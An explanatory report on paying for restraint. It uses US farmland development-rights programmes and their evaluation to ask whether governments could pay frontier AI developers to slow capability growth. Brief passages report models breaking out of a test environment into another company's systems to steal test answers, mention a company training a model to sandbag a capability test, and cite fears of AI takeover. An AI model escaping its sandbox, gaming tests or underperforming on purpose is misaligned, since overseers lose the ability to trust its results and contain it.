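# Paying for Restraint: How Governments Compensate Those Who Forgo Development, and Whether It Could Work for AI

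## What it means to pay for restraint

A restraint payment is money, or some other benefit, given to someone in return for not doing something they were otherwise free to do. A farmer accepts one when she sells a county the right to build houses on her land and keeps farming it. Governments have also paid landowners to leave forests standing, power companies to stop burning coal, and another country to stop making plutonium. In 2026 the heads of several large artificial intelligence companies began to argue that their industry should move more slowly, but the debate that followed was about voluntary agreements and laws, and seldom about payment. Whether a government could buy such a slowdown depends on how these bargains work, and farmland is the clearest example.

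In September 2008, Monmouth County, New Jersey, and a local conservation foundation bought the development rights to Holly Crest Farm in Middletown for $2.5 million. A development right is the legal permission to put an asset to a more intensive use, and an owner can sell it separately from the asset. After such a sale, the farmer keeps the land and can plough it, rent it out or leave it to her children. The deal normally takes the form of an easement, a restriction in the land records that bars her and all later owners from building a housing development there. An appraiser normally works out the price.

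Every bargain of this kind needs the same parts. The seller must be free to act. If zoning had already forbidden houses on the farm, the county would have paid for nothing. She gives up a defined activity, here housebuilding, rather than taking on a general duty to look after the countryside. The payer must offer at least her reserve price, the lowest sum she would accept. The bargain also sets how long the restraint lasts. An easement usually has no end date, whereas under the federal Conservation Reserve Program the government pays farmers a yearly rent to keep some of their land out of production, and the restraint can end when the rent does. Finally, the payer needs a way to check that the seller is complying, which on a farm can be as simple as driving past.

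### Bans, taxes, compulsory purchase and subsidies

A ban can bring about the same restraint without the seller's consent and without any money. In June 2026 Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic member of Congress, introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress had legislated safeguards against the dangers of AI. The builders would get nothing for waiting. The bill has not become law, according to NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?*

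A tax lets the actor continue but requires it to pay the government, rather than the reverse. One proposal is to tax compute, the computing power that companies use to train, test or run AI systems. Such a tax can affect a company's choices in much the same way as a restraint payment. Suppose a company earns π(x) from using x hours of computing. A tax of t dollars an hour leaves it with π(x) − tx. A payment of t dollars for each hour its use falls below a baseline b leaves it with π(x) + t(b − x). The two amounts differ by the fixed sum tb, so the same x is most profitable in both cases.

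A payment for restraint differs from a tax in who ends up richer and in what the payer has to know. A tax collector only has to count the computing hours a company used. Someone paying for restraint also has to estimate how many the company would have used without the payment, and the company has an incentive to exaggerate that baseline. The two are also equivalent only if the company stays in the country and in business. Pascual Restrepo, an economist at Yale, has warned that heavy taxes on computing could push American AI development overseas, according to the business news site PYMNTS. A payment doesn't give a company that reason to leave, but it may well attract new companies that want to be paid too.

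In a compulsory purchase, the government pays the owner, but the owner cannot refuse. A county that needs a field for a road can take it and pay the farmer an amount set by an appraiser or a court, even if she would not have sold for twice as much. But if the county wants her development right, it has to offer a sum she will accept.

A restraint payment is most easily confused with a subsidy for some other, more welcome activity. In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed a 25% tax credit for companies that invest in AI security research. To qualify, a company would have had to spend more on this research than it did the year before and publish its findings, according to Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025). A company could have met those conditions and still trained a much larger model that year.

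A 1964 New Jersey law taxed farmland based on what it could produce as farmland. This made it cheaper to keep farming, but owners could still sell to a builder at any time. By the late 1970s, land had become so valuable that the tax saving no longer outweighed builders' offers, so from 1981 the state paid owners to accept restrictions on development.

### Why land is the easy case

Paying for restraint is harder than buying a good because the buyer may be paying for restraint that would have happened anyway. Additionality is the extent to which the payment caused the restraint. For example, a county can pay full price for the development right of a farmer who never meant to build, in which case the restriction does not change how the land is used.

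Leakage is the part of the restrained activity that reappears in another place, firm or form. If the builder puts the same houses on the next farm along the road, the county's payment has only changed where they are built.

A proxy is a quantity that a payer measures in place of an activity it cannot measure directly. A payer who wants cleaner air might count the tonnes of coal a plant buys, which gives the plant's owner a reason to lower the count by the cheapest means, whether or not the air improves.

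Development on land is easy to measure and restrict. Anyone can see a house from the road or from an aircraft, so the payer hardly needs a proxy. A field cannot move to another county, and a public register shows who owns it and which restrictions bind it, so a later buyer cannot claim not to have known. But the county still cannot know what the farmer would have done without the money (additionality), and a builder can still build next door (leakage). Restraint in AI training is harder to secure on every count, because training happens inside buildings where outsiders cannot see it, on machines that a company can rent in another country, and no register like the one for land exists.

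### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is a company that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It builds each new system, or model, in stages. In pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage, the model acquires its basic abilities by learning from a huge body of data, as UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explains. The company then trains and tests the model further before selling access through products like ChatGPT or Claude.

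All of this takes compute, which comes from specialised chips in data centres, and the same chips can do very different jobs. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes a sample of the disclosure it proposes for companies. In the sample, 64% of a company's compute goes to capabilities R&D, which is the research, experiments and training intended to make AI systems more capable. Another 19% goes to serving customers, and 7% sits idle. Most of the rest goes to research with other aims and to programs that screen for misuse. These figures are illustrative and don't come from any company's accounts, but they suggest that a slowdown would mainly affect capabilities R&D.

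Restraint in AI development would not directly affect customers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow and people could still use today's chatbots as they do now. Most of the 2026 debate concerned a milder course called pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capabilities without stopping it.

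### The argument over pacing

The main worry behind pacing is that AI has begun to do AI research. If models take over the design and training of their successors, each generation might build the next one faster than people can follow, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, warns that models could then acquire abilities useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons before anyone had prepared a defence. It also warns that companies could lose control of their own systems, or that one company could get so far ahead that it held too much power.

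The second of these was no longer hypothetical by July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They did so to steal the answers to the test they were taking.

Evidence that progress is speeding up is more mixed. IFP notes that independent benchmarking by Epoch AI, a research group, showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. A few months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Both findings can be right, since Epoch AI used public tests across the industry while METR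 looked inside a single company.

Even a company that believes all this is reluctant to slow down, because its rivals would keep going. Rodriguez argues that every week a company holds back, its competitors can win over its customers, investors and best researchers, so nobody wants to go first. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. A payment looks relevant here because it could make up some of what the first company to slow down would lose, but it would not by itself stop the others from overtaking that company.

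Opponents of a slowdown argue that it would delay the benefits of more capable AI, which could include faster economic growth and new cures. For the same reason, IFP says that nobody should take the decision lightly, though it favours preparing for pacing. Smaller companies fear that a freeze would keep today's leaders ahead. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, estimates that his institute's model is about six months behind the best. He says in WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* that whoever had the strongest model on the day of the freeze would dominate the market. Some customers have sued, alleging that a joint slowdown would break antitrust law.

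The objection with the most political weight concerns China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). How much ground America would lose is open to dispute. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If that is right, a slower America would leave Chinese developers with less to copy, and limits on American compute would shrink America's lead but probably not eliminate it. Nobody can directly observe what these figures estimate, but they are evidence against the assumption that China would continue at full speed whatever America did.

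### Slowing by agreement or by law

The public debate took shape on 28 July 2026, when employees of the leading AI companies published a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 had signed by the next day, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that pacing would need (reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*), but they did not ask any company to slow down.

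In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can catch up. Two days later, President Trump responded by telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, judged Congress to be divided and inactive. The lawmakers who led the drafting of three state AI safety laws had already turned to the companies, calling on them in a New York State Assembly (2026) statement to agree immediately on a framework for pacing.

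By the end of November, Amodei had proposed that federal law include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he rejected a halt to AI development as neither feasible nor desirable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had meanwhile voluntarily postponed one large training run without compensation.

Other proposals are also mostly rules or taxes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* considers taxes on AI output, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training, finds them all inadequate, and recommends a hard cap on the compute that companies spend on internal research. Larsen and Dean also want a cap. IFP comes closest to proposing payment when it speaks of "incentivizing" companies to move resources away from the riskiest research once they cross a danger threshold, which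 could mean payments or penalties. But none of the titles of IFP's 23 recommendations mentions paying developers to slow down, and the spending there is for things like government expertise and prizes for verification technology.

### A search for a paid scheme

A limited search up to early December 2026 found no government programme that pays an AI developer to slow down. Such an arrangement could still exist, for example as a private clause in a government contract, which the search would not have found.

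The closest example found would have paid for restraint in regulating AI rather than in developing it. In 2025 Senate leaders proposed $500 million a year to help states develop AI, on condition that they paused any effort to regulate it until 2035, according to Fisher Phillips' *Senate leaders water down 10 year state AI law ban*. This was recognisably a restraint payment, because the states were free to legislate and the proposal offered them money not to. The Senate later dropped the plan.

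Most of what a restraint payment requires is missing for AI developers. They do have something to sell, since American companies are largely free to train bigger models. But the activity they would be paid to forgo is harder to define than housebuilding, because the same chips can serve customers in the morning and run experiments in the afternoon. The administration does not want a slowdown, let alone to pay for one, and Congress would have to approve the money. The Democrats' victory in November's midterm elections may change the politics, though Ocasio-Cortez's bill would prohibit construction without paying anyone. Checking compliance would also be difficult. *Same Song, New Ticker*, on the blog Tech Trenches, observed of Anthropic's delay that nobody outside the company had ever seen the original start date. Any account of how a restraint payment would work for AI is therefore inferred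 from other fields, and the inference is weakest where the original scheme relied on a visible asset that could not be moved.

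## How governments buy development rights on land

American governments have been buying development rights from farmers for about fifty years. The federal government mostly does this by funding other buyers. Through the Agricultural Conservation Easement Program, the Department of Agriculture's Natural Resources Conservation Service (NRCS) gives money to a state, a county, a tribe or a land trust (a charity that protects land). The recipient buys, holds and enforces the easement.

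### One purchase from start to finish

Suppose a farmer owns 100 acres on the edge of a growing town. The figures for her farm are invented, but the steps are those of the federal program. She starts by approaching a local land trust. Her land has to be privately owned, and her average income has to be below a federal limit.

The land trust must also qualify. The federal rule, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, requires it to show that it can acquire, manage and enforce easements and has enough staff to monitor them. The easement lasts forever, or for as long as state law allows, so the government needs a buyer that can keep monitoring the land long after the purchase.

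The land trust makes the farmer a written offer and applies for federal money. According to NRCS's *ACEP-ALE News Flashes* (2026), the application consists of a form describing the parcel, a map, proof of ownership, the offer and a few supporting documents. The agency takes applications all year but ranks them in batches, so an application that misses the cut-off waits for the next batch. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the ranking can use a scoring system that combines the soil's farming potential with the farm's location, its access to markets and the use of adjacent land.

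If the farm ranks high enough, an appraiser values the easement. The farmer then signs a deed, the land trust pays her, and the deed goes into the county's land records.

From then on, the land trust must check the farm every year, according to the Farmland Information Center's guide to the program for owners. The trust then writes a report on whether the land complies with the deed. Federal staff normally stay away, but under a section of the rule reproduced by FindLaw, they may enter the land if the report is missing or inadequate, or if the government has good reason to believe that someone has broken the terms.

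If the farmer's son inherits the land and starts building houses on it, the land trust should act first. If it doesn't, NRCS can send the trust a written notice describing the breach and giving it 180 days to fix the problem, or no time at all if waiting would cause immediate and serious damage. As a backstop, the federal government has the right to enforce the easement itself. As of 2007, when Liu and Lynch, two economists at the University of Maryland, reviewed these programs, the courts had upheld the restrictions.

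The son can't end the easement by repaying what his mother received, either. Under the eCFR rule, NRCS may end an easement only to meet a compelling public need that has no practicable alternative. The government must then receive the easement's fair market value, plus any costs and damages. If builders would now pay three times as much for the land, the cost of ending the easement has risen too.

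### What the appraiser subtracts

The price rests on a subtraction. If U is what the land would sell for with no restriction, and R is what it would sell for with the restriction in place, the development right is worth

E = U − R.

Say the farmer's land would fetch $12,000 an acre from a builder and $4,500 an acre from someone who could only farm it. Her development right is worth the difference, $7,500 an acre, or $750,000 for all 100 acres. After selling the right, she has $750,000 in cash and land worth $450,000, which together equal the $1.2 million the unrestricted farm was worth. But if she never wanted to sell to a builder, she has been paid for an option she did not value.

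The restricted value depends mainly on farm income. If an acre earns $180 a year and buyers expect a 4% return, they will pay about $4,500 for it ($180 ÷ 0.04). The unrestricted value also includes the chance to sell to a builder later, so a field that no builder wants this year can still sell for more than its value as farmland.

The value of a development right is the difference between two prices, so it can change by a larger percentage than either. If the unrestricted price in this example fell by a quarter, to $9,000, and farm income stayed the same, the value of the right would fall by 40%, from $7,500 to $4,500.

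### Suffolk County

Much the same thing happened in Suffolk County, on eastern Long Island in New York, in one of the country's first purchases of development rights. Neighbouring Nassau County still had many working farms at the end of the Second World War, but by 1970 it had lost them to suburbs. John Klein, who became Suffolk's county executive in 1972, proposed buying development rights to prevent the same loss in Suffolk, and the county legislature passed a law to set up the program.

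The appraisers submitted their figures in 1975, as New York City's financial collapse was driving up the cost of municipal borrowing, and the legislature refused to go ahead. A year later it approved $21 million for the rights to 60 farms. By then the market for building land had fallen, and the county ordered new appraisals, which came to $10.2 million. The first farmer to sign up, Nathaniel Talmadge, was first offered $4,525 an acre and settled for $2,725.

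The restricted value was harder to estimate. Every farm on Long Island had some prospect of development, and buyers paid for that prospect, so the appraisers could not use local sales to find what the land was worth for farming alone. Instead, they used prices from northern Massachusetts, southern New Jersey and the black-soil farms of Orange County, New York, where nobody expected to build, and adjusted them for differences in soil, irrigation, transport and growing season.

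### How much governments have bought

States soon followed, with Maryland and Massachusetts both introducing statewide programs in 1977 (Liu and Lynch, 2007, *Do Agricultural Preservation Programs Affect Farmland Conversion?*). In *Do Agricultural Land Preservation Programs Reduce Farmland Loss?*, Liu and Lynch (2011) counted more than 80 state and local bodies that had bought rights on 2.23 million acres for $5.47 billion, or about $2,450 an acre. That total is well over a decade old, so the current figure must be higher.

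In the 2025 fiscal year NRCS committed nearly $175 million in federal money to easements on 181 farms and ranches, covering more than 200,000 acres. That is less than $900 an acre, partly because the federal money covers only a share of each easement's price. The figure is probably also low because the program includes large western ranches, where an acre is worth much less to a builder than it is near New York or Baltimore. One easement in Arizona covers 33,000 acres.

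The whole federal easement program, which also pays for restoring wetlands, has $625 million for 2026 and should have $700 million by 2029. In spring 2026, NRCS opened a second round of applications for farmland easements, with $200 million available, according to Fink (2026), in *AFT Statement on NRCS ACEP Funding Announcement*.

### Maryland's discount auction

Most programs pay the appraised value or some share of it. Maryland instead asks owners to submit a bid before anyone has appraised the land. The state then pays for two appraisals, picks the one it considers more accurate, and subtracts the land's value as a farm, which it calculates by formula. It divides the owner's bid by the result. A ratio of 0.8 means the owner has, in effect, offered a 20% discount.

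The state buys from the lowest ratio upwards until the year's budget runs out, and it pays each successful owner what he or she bid. Three invented farms show how the ranking works:

| Farm | Appraised development right, per acre | Owner's bid, per acre | Ratio | Order of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $7,500 | $6,000 | 0.80 | Second |
| B | $2,000 | $1,900 | 0.95 | Third |
| C | $5,000 | $3,500 | 0.70 | First |

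Farm B is by far the cheapest per acre, but the state buys it last. Its development right is cheap because builders have little interest in the land. If Maryland took the lowest bids, it would protect more acres, but they would be the ones least likely to be built on. An owner whose bid exceeds the appraisal may still get an offer at the appraised value if money remains, and unsuccessful bidders can bid again in a later round.

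By 2003 the program had protected 228,854 acres, about a tenth of Maryland's farmland. After 25 years, an escape clause let an owner ask to lift the restriction by proving that no kind of farming on the land was profitable and repaying the current value of the development right. Nobody had used the clause when *Three Empirical Studies in Market Design* (Stocking, 2009) described the program.

Stocking's dissertation includes a study with John Horowitz and Lori Lynch of nearly two decades of bids in Carroll County, near Baltimore. They wanted to know how far owners' bids exceeded their reserve prices. Nobody can observe a reserve price, so they treated each bid as a product of four quantities:

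bid = D × θ × γ × ω

Here D is what the owner thinks the development right would fetch on the market. The owner's reserve price is D × θ, where θ is below 1 if the owner likes farming enough to accept less than D. The markup γ is what the owner adds in the hope of getting more than the reserve price, and ω is a safety margin.

Owners need the safety margin because they bid without knowing exactly what their land is worth. An owner who underestimates its value will bid low, and a low bid is likely to win. The winners will therefore include many people who guessed too low, a problem economists call the winner's curse. A careful owner allows for this by asking for more.

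To separate these quantities, the three economists used the order in which owners bid. They argued that farmers with the lowest reserve prices would enter and win early, leaving owners who wanted more money. The gradual rise in bids as the state bought more farms would then show how θ varied among owners. They estimated γ from the way bids responded to competition, and ω by comparing first-time bidders with owners who had already bid unsuccessfully once and so had seen an appraisal of their land.

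Economists found that bids in Maryland were 5% to 15% above owners' reserve prices, and that first-time bidders added another 8% to 14% for safety. Each extra bidder lowered bids by 0.1% to 1.4%. Part of the safety margin may be avoidable. Delaware appraises the land before owners bid, and the economists suggested that doing the same in Maryland might lower bids.

In the versions of the model that the economists trusted most, every owner's estimated reserve price (the least they would have accepted) was below 80% of the appraised value of the development right, while the typical successful bid was 89%. An appraisal measures the right's market value, and a farmer who wants to keep farming may be willing to sell it for much less.

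If so, the state might have done better to make every owner the same offer instead of holding an auction. But in the economists' simulation, a fixed offer of about 60% of the appraised value would have bought 24,896 acres for $53.3 million, while the auction would have bought 27,841 acres for slightly less money, a 12% advantage for the auction. That advantage shrank to about 5% once they allowed for the safety margin in the bids.

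A gap that small could easily come from the model rather than the auction. One reason to suspect this is that an earlier version of the study (Horowitz, Lynch and Stocking, *Competition-Based Environmental Policy*, 2007) concluded the opposite, that a fixed offer of 50% would have preserved more land. Maryland never made either offer, so no data can settle the question. But the bids and appraisals on file show, without any model, that many owners sold at a discount.

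Another weakness of the ranking was that it gave farms no credit for being next to one the state had already protected, so the protected farms ended up scattered (Liu and Lynch 2009). In 1997 Maryland added a separate program that concentrates its money in chosen areas.

### Whether the programs slow the loss of farmland

A county can buy many easements and still lose its farms. By about 2001, Maryland's state program had preserved 198,276 acres, but over the same period owners had converted 371,000 acres to housing and commercial use. Without the program, owners might have developed more land, or the same amount if the state had mostly paid people who were never going to build.

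Counties are most likely to start a program when they are losing farmland fast, so comparing counties with and without programs will not show whether the programs slow the loss. Liu and Lynch tried to correct for this with propensity score matching. They assembled records for 263 counties in six mid-Atlantic states from 1949 to 1997, divided into ten periods of four or five years. No county had a program at the start of 1978, but 44% did by 1997.

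They first estimated how likely each county was to have a program from its population, incomes, house prices, unemployment, the importance of farming and several other characteristics. Then they compared each county that had a program with counties that had none but had a similar likelihood. A county with a likelihood of 40%, for example, might be compared with counties between 38% and 42%. If the estimate accounts for everything that affects both the decision to start a program and the loss of farmland, any remaining difference in farmland loss is the effect of the program.

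In this first version, a working paper, a program cut farmland loss by 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points per period. Counties lost an average of 7.31% of their farmland per period, so this was a 30% to 42% reduction. The journal version, by Liu and Lynch in 2011, put the reduction at 40% to 55%, or 375 to 550 acres a year in each county.

The estimates in acres are easier to trust than the percentages. The working paper's average loss of 7.31% per period covers half a century, most of it before any program existed. Between 1978 and 1997 the average was only 3.44%. Even the smallest estimate, 2.2 percentage points, would be a 64% reduction from that average, which seems too large for programs that had enrolled a modest share of the land. The smallest estimates also came from the strictest comparison, in which Liu and Lynch matched counties only with others in the same period.

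Matching also accounts only for what the researchers measured. A county whose voters care about the countryside might both buy easements and zone its farmland more strictly. Zoning was not among the characteristics Liu and Lynch listed, so they could have attributed some of its effect to the easements. They recognised the general problem and tested how strong a hidden influence would have to be to overturn their result. The farm census they used records that land left farming but not what it became, and some of it may have gone back to forest. An earlier study by Lynch and a colleague, which did not account for why counties adopt programs, had found no effect.

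On balance, the evidence suggests that these programs slow the loss of farmland, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The evidence is also only at the county level, so it can't show whether any particular easement changed what the landowner did.

### Letting the developer pay

A government can also arrange for a developer to buy the right. Under a transferable development rights program, a farmer sells her right to build to a developer, who uses it to build more houses in another part of the county than zoning would otherwise allow there. Her land then carries an easement, as it would if the county had bought the right. Calvert County, Maryland, introduced the first such program in the mid-Atlantic states, and nearby Montgomery County soon followed.

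Suppose the zoning lets the farmer build one house for every five acres, which gives her 20 development rights. To match the appraised value of $750,000, she needs $37,500 for each. A builder in town has permission for 40 apartments and could fit 50 on the site. If each additional apartment would earn him $50,000 before the cost of the right, he will profit by buying ten rights from her at that price. The county spends nothing on the purchase, and the additional apartments go where it wants them.

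The arrangement works only if the builder has no cheaper way to get permission for the extra apartments. If the town council will grant it for a small fee, or if the site already allows more apartments than people want to buy, the builder has no reason to pay the farmer. The county therefore has to restrict one group of owners to create customers for another. Horowitz and colleagues left such programs out of their study of voluntary schemes because of this regulatory side.

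Liu and Lynch cite research showing that a county can protect a lot of farmland this way and still lose farmland just as fast overall, if developers use the rights to build houses on other farmland.

### When the seller's appraiser sets the price

An owner who donates an easement to a land trust can deduct its value from her federal taxable income as a charitable gift, so the government pays by collecting less tax. Nobody negotiates on the government's behalf, whereas in a purchase someone on the buyer's side has a reason to question the price. The donor hires the appraiser, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) sees the valuation only when the tax return arrives.

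Promoters turned this into an investment known as a syndicated conservation easement. In a hypothetical deal, a promoter buys the same 100 acres for their market price of $1.2 million, puts them in a partnership, and sells shares in it to wealthy investors for $1.8 million. An appraiser then declares that the land's best use is as a luxury resort and values it at $6 million. The partnership donates an easement and claims a deduction of $5.55 million, which is the appraised value minus the $450,000 the land is worth with the easement in place.

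At a tax rate of 37%, that deduction saves the investors about $2.05 million, so they make a profit of roughly $250,000. The promoter keeps $600,000 before expenses. The Treasury gives up more than $2 million for a development right that the market valued at $750,000. The appraiser used the same formula an honest appraiser would, U − R, but with a value for U that no buyer had offered. The land's recent sale for $1.2 million was the best evidence of its value, but the appraiser used the resort to justify ignoring it.

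In December 2016 the IRS began requiring participants to report any such deal whose promoters offered a deduction of at least 2.5 times the amount invested. Congress went further in December 2022 with the SECURE 2.0 Act. A partnership now generally loses its whole deduction if it claims more than 2.5 times what the partners have invested in the land. The law exempts family partnerships and partnerships that have held the land for at least three years.

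The multiple is well chosen, because an investor who pays tax at 37% and deducts 2.5 times his investment saves only 92.5 cents for each dollar he put in (37% × 2.5). He loses money if federal tax is his only saving. In the example, even if all of the investors' $1.8 million counted as investment in the land, they could claim at most $4.5 million, and a claim of $5.55 million would leave them with no deduction at all. Congress tied the deduction to what investors had actually paid instead of trying to make appraisals of hypothetical resorts more accurate.

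### What the scheme needs from land

The price of a development right is credible when similar land sells often, both with and without the right to build. Suffolk's appraisers had to go to Massachusetts to find sales of land without that right. If an asset has never sold without the right in question, an appraiser has no restricted price to subtract from the unrestricted one, and the right's value is left to argument between people who want it high and people who want it low.

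A yearly inspection is enough because building is slow and a new house will still be there when the inspector comes. The land records matter as much as the inspections because they attach the promise to the land. The promise therefore survives a bankruptcy, and no owner can escape it by starting a new company.

Farmland programs also benefit from having many landowners and counties to compare. Many Maryland farmers had similar development rights to sell, so the state could rank them and turn away anyone who asked for too much. Liu and Lynch could estimate what the programs achieved only because hundreds of comparable counties had no program. A government that wanted to pay frontier AI developers for restraint would be dealing with a handful of companies, each different. If the farmland programs are any guide, it would struggle to hold down the price and to estimate what the payments had achieved.

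## What an AI developer could be paid to forgo

A county that buys a development right can identify the field and describe the houses that nobody may build on it. AI capability has no title deed, so a government paying a developer for restraint would need another way to define in the contract what the developer is giving up.

The most direct choice would be to limit capability itself, with the developer promising not to build anything that scores above a certain level on an agreed test. But a company often learns how capable a model is only after training it, when it may already have broken its promise. It could also train the model to do badly on the test, although *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project in August 2026, says auditors could probably detect this.

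The alternative is to restrict what goes into a model. Larsen and Dean, from the same group, argue that any real slowdown must either reduce an input, such as compute or the labour of people and AI systems, or make a company use its inputs less efficiently. Most people who have proposed such limits were thinking of laws or voluntary commitments.

### A large training run

A developer could sell a promise to cancel or delay a particular training run. Anthropic delayed one by at least six weeks without being paid, moving the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief could copy. It also wanted to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more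 than 100 others were due to join them, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

A contract for a delay like this would leave the company free to serve customers, refine its existing models and run experiments. The experiments would undermine the delay because they produce better training methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts this algorithmic progress at about 3.5 times a year, so a given amount of compute can do what took 3.5 times as much a year earlier. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 16% more out of the same chips. A company that promised never to use more compute than it did for its last model could, a year later, match a run that would once have needed 3.5 times that amount.

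A payer could ask for a much longer delay, or for a limit on the size of training runs, tightened every year. Neither would stop the company from improving a model it had already trained. If the contract covers only pretraining, the company can move its chips to the later stages of training and sell the result as a new model.

### The date of release or of internal use

A government could instead pay a developer to delay releasing a finished model. The company would lose months of sales, and anyone could see whether it had complied. But ChinaTalk doesn't count a release delay as pacing, because capabilities keep growing inside the company.

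*AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that every frontier model speeds up work on its successor, even if only the company's own staff can use it. If so, paying a company to delay releases would make the public wait longer for each model while the company's lead over the public grew. The delay might still be worth buying for other reasons, such as giving testers more time or leaving Chinese developers with fewer new models to learn from.

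A delay to internal use is closer to what a payer would want. Amodei has suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to develop more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. If each generation of models took six months to build and no work on the next could begin until the wait was over, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 8% and a 90-day wait by about half. The true effect would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait.

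The AI Futures Project has considered a stricter version, in which a company could do its AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. It could still sell new models to the public immediately. A company would lose most from the restriction if AI was greatly accelerating its research. A company that doubted this should expect to lose little, and might therefore accept a small payment for complying.

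Deciding what counts as AI research is difficult. An engineer could ask the new model to check a program for security flaws, which is permitted, and then use the improved program in the next training run. An outside contractor could buy access to the new model, do the research with it and sell the results to the company. An exception for safety research would be useful, but the company could also use it to continue other research by calling it safety research.

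### A share of compute

Larsen and Dean's November 2026 proposal would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to making AI more capable. Their definition of this work includes training, experiments on algorithms and data, producing and filtering training data, and any internal use of models to help with these. It also includes work that makes a model both safer and more capable.

Everything else stays allowed. In their illustration, capabilities R&D falls from 64% of compute to 19%, while serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Screening for misuse and research with other aims each grow from 4% to 11%. The company would still earn money from many of the chips it reassigned, so it should want less compensation than it would for leaving them idle.

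Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the very fast progress they expect from recursive self-improvement, by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they want governments to use it to set up something more durable. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

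The value of that year depends on when the explosion would otherwise come. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. AI reaches that level roughly when a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI. Dean is one of the forecasters, so the estimates of the delay and the date do not come from independent groups.

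In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts. He uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI systems can handle only much shorter tasks in real research than benchmarks suggest. He finds that the gap between forecast and reality at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026. If he is right, a government that bought a year of restraint in 2027 would be buying it too early.

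Other models also suggest that less compute means slower progress. One of them, in *How slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, makes software efficiency grow at the rate

g = R ÷ D(S).

Here R is research effort, S is the level the software has already reached, and D is the difficulty of improving it further. D rises with S as researchers use up the easier ideas. A company with less compute can put in less effort, so it takes longer to get from one level to the next. The model assumes that a company with a tenth of the compute never has to retrain its AI from scratch, which would take it especially long. A real tenfold cut in compute would therefore probably slow progress somewhat more than the model predicts.

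*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* measures progress by the length of the tasks an AI model can complete. In its forecasting model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of task length. The paper checks this against models of different sizes in two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, task length grew by a roughly constant factor each time training compute grew by a given factor. Two families of older models are weak evidence for a forecast about frontier models, but the pattern fits ChinaTalk's observation that each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last. A company that gave up much of its compute could therefore fall behind by less than the size of the cut suggests.

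A cap on the share of chips used for capabilities research is also weaker than a cap on their number. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses 64,000 for capabilities research. A 15% cap cuts that to 15,000. If the developer's total triples every year, the same 15% allows 45,000 chips after one year and 135,000 after two, more than twice what it used before the cap. A payer who wanted to hold research below its original level would have to lower the percentage regularly or cap the number of chips instead.

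The company could also continue the work unseen. Larsen and Dean worry most about capabilities research that the company runs on unreported computers or puts in the wrong category. They note that both can happen without intent to deceive. For example, a customer could use the developer's models to produce training data and then sell it back to the developer. The chips would count as serving customers, although they had helped train the next model. AI Futures Project proposes that companies agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data. Auditors could check some of this, but researchers would still find better algorithms with the remaining compute.

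### Paying for other work instead

Setting a minimum share of a company's compute for some uses also limits the share left for everything else. In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested minimums of 70% for serving outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. If the minimum for customers were 100%, frontier training would stop.

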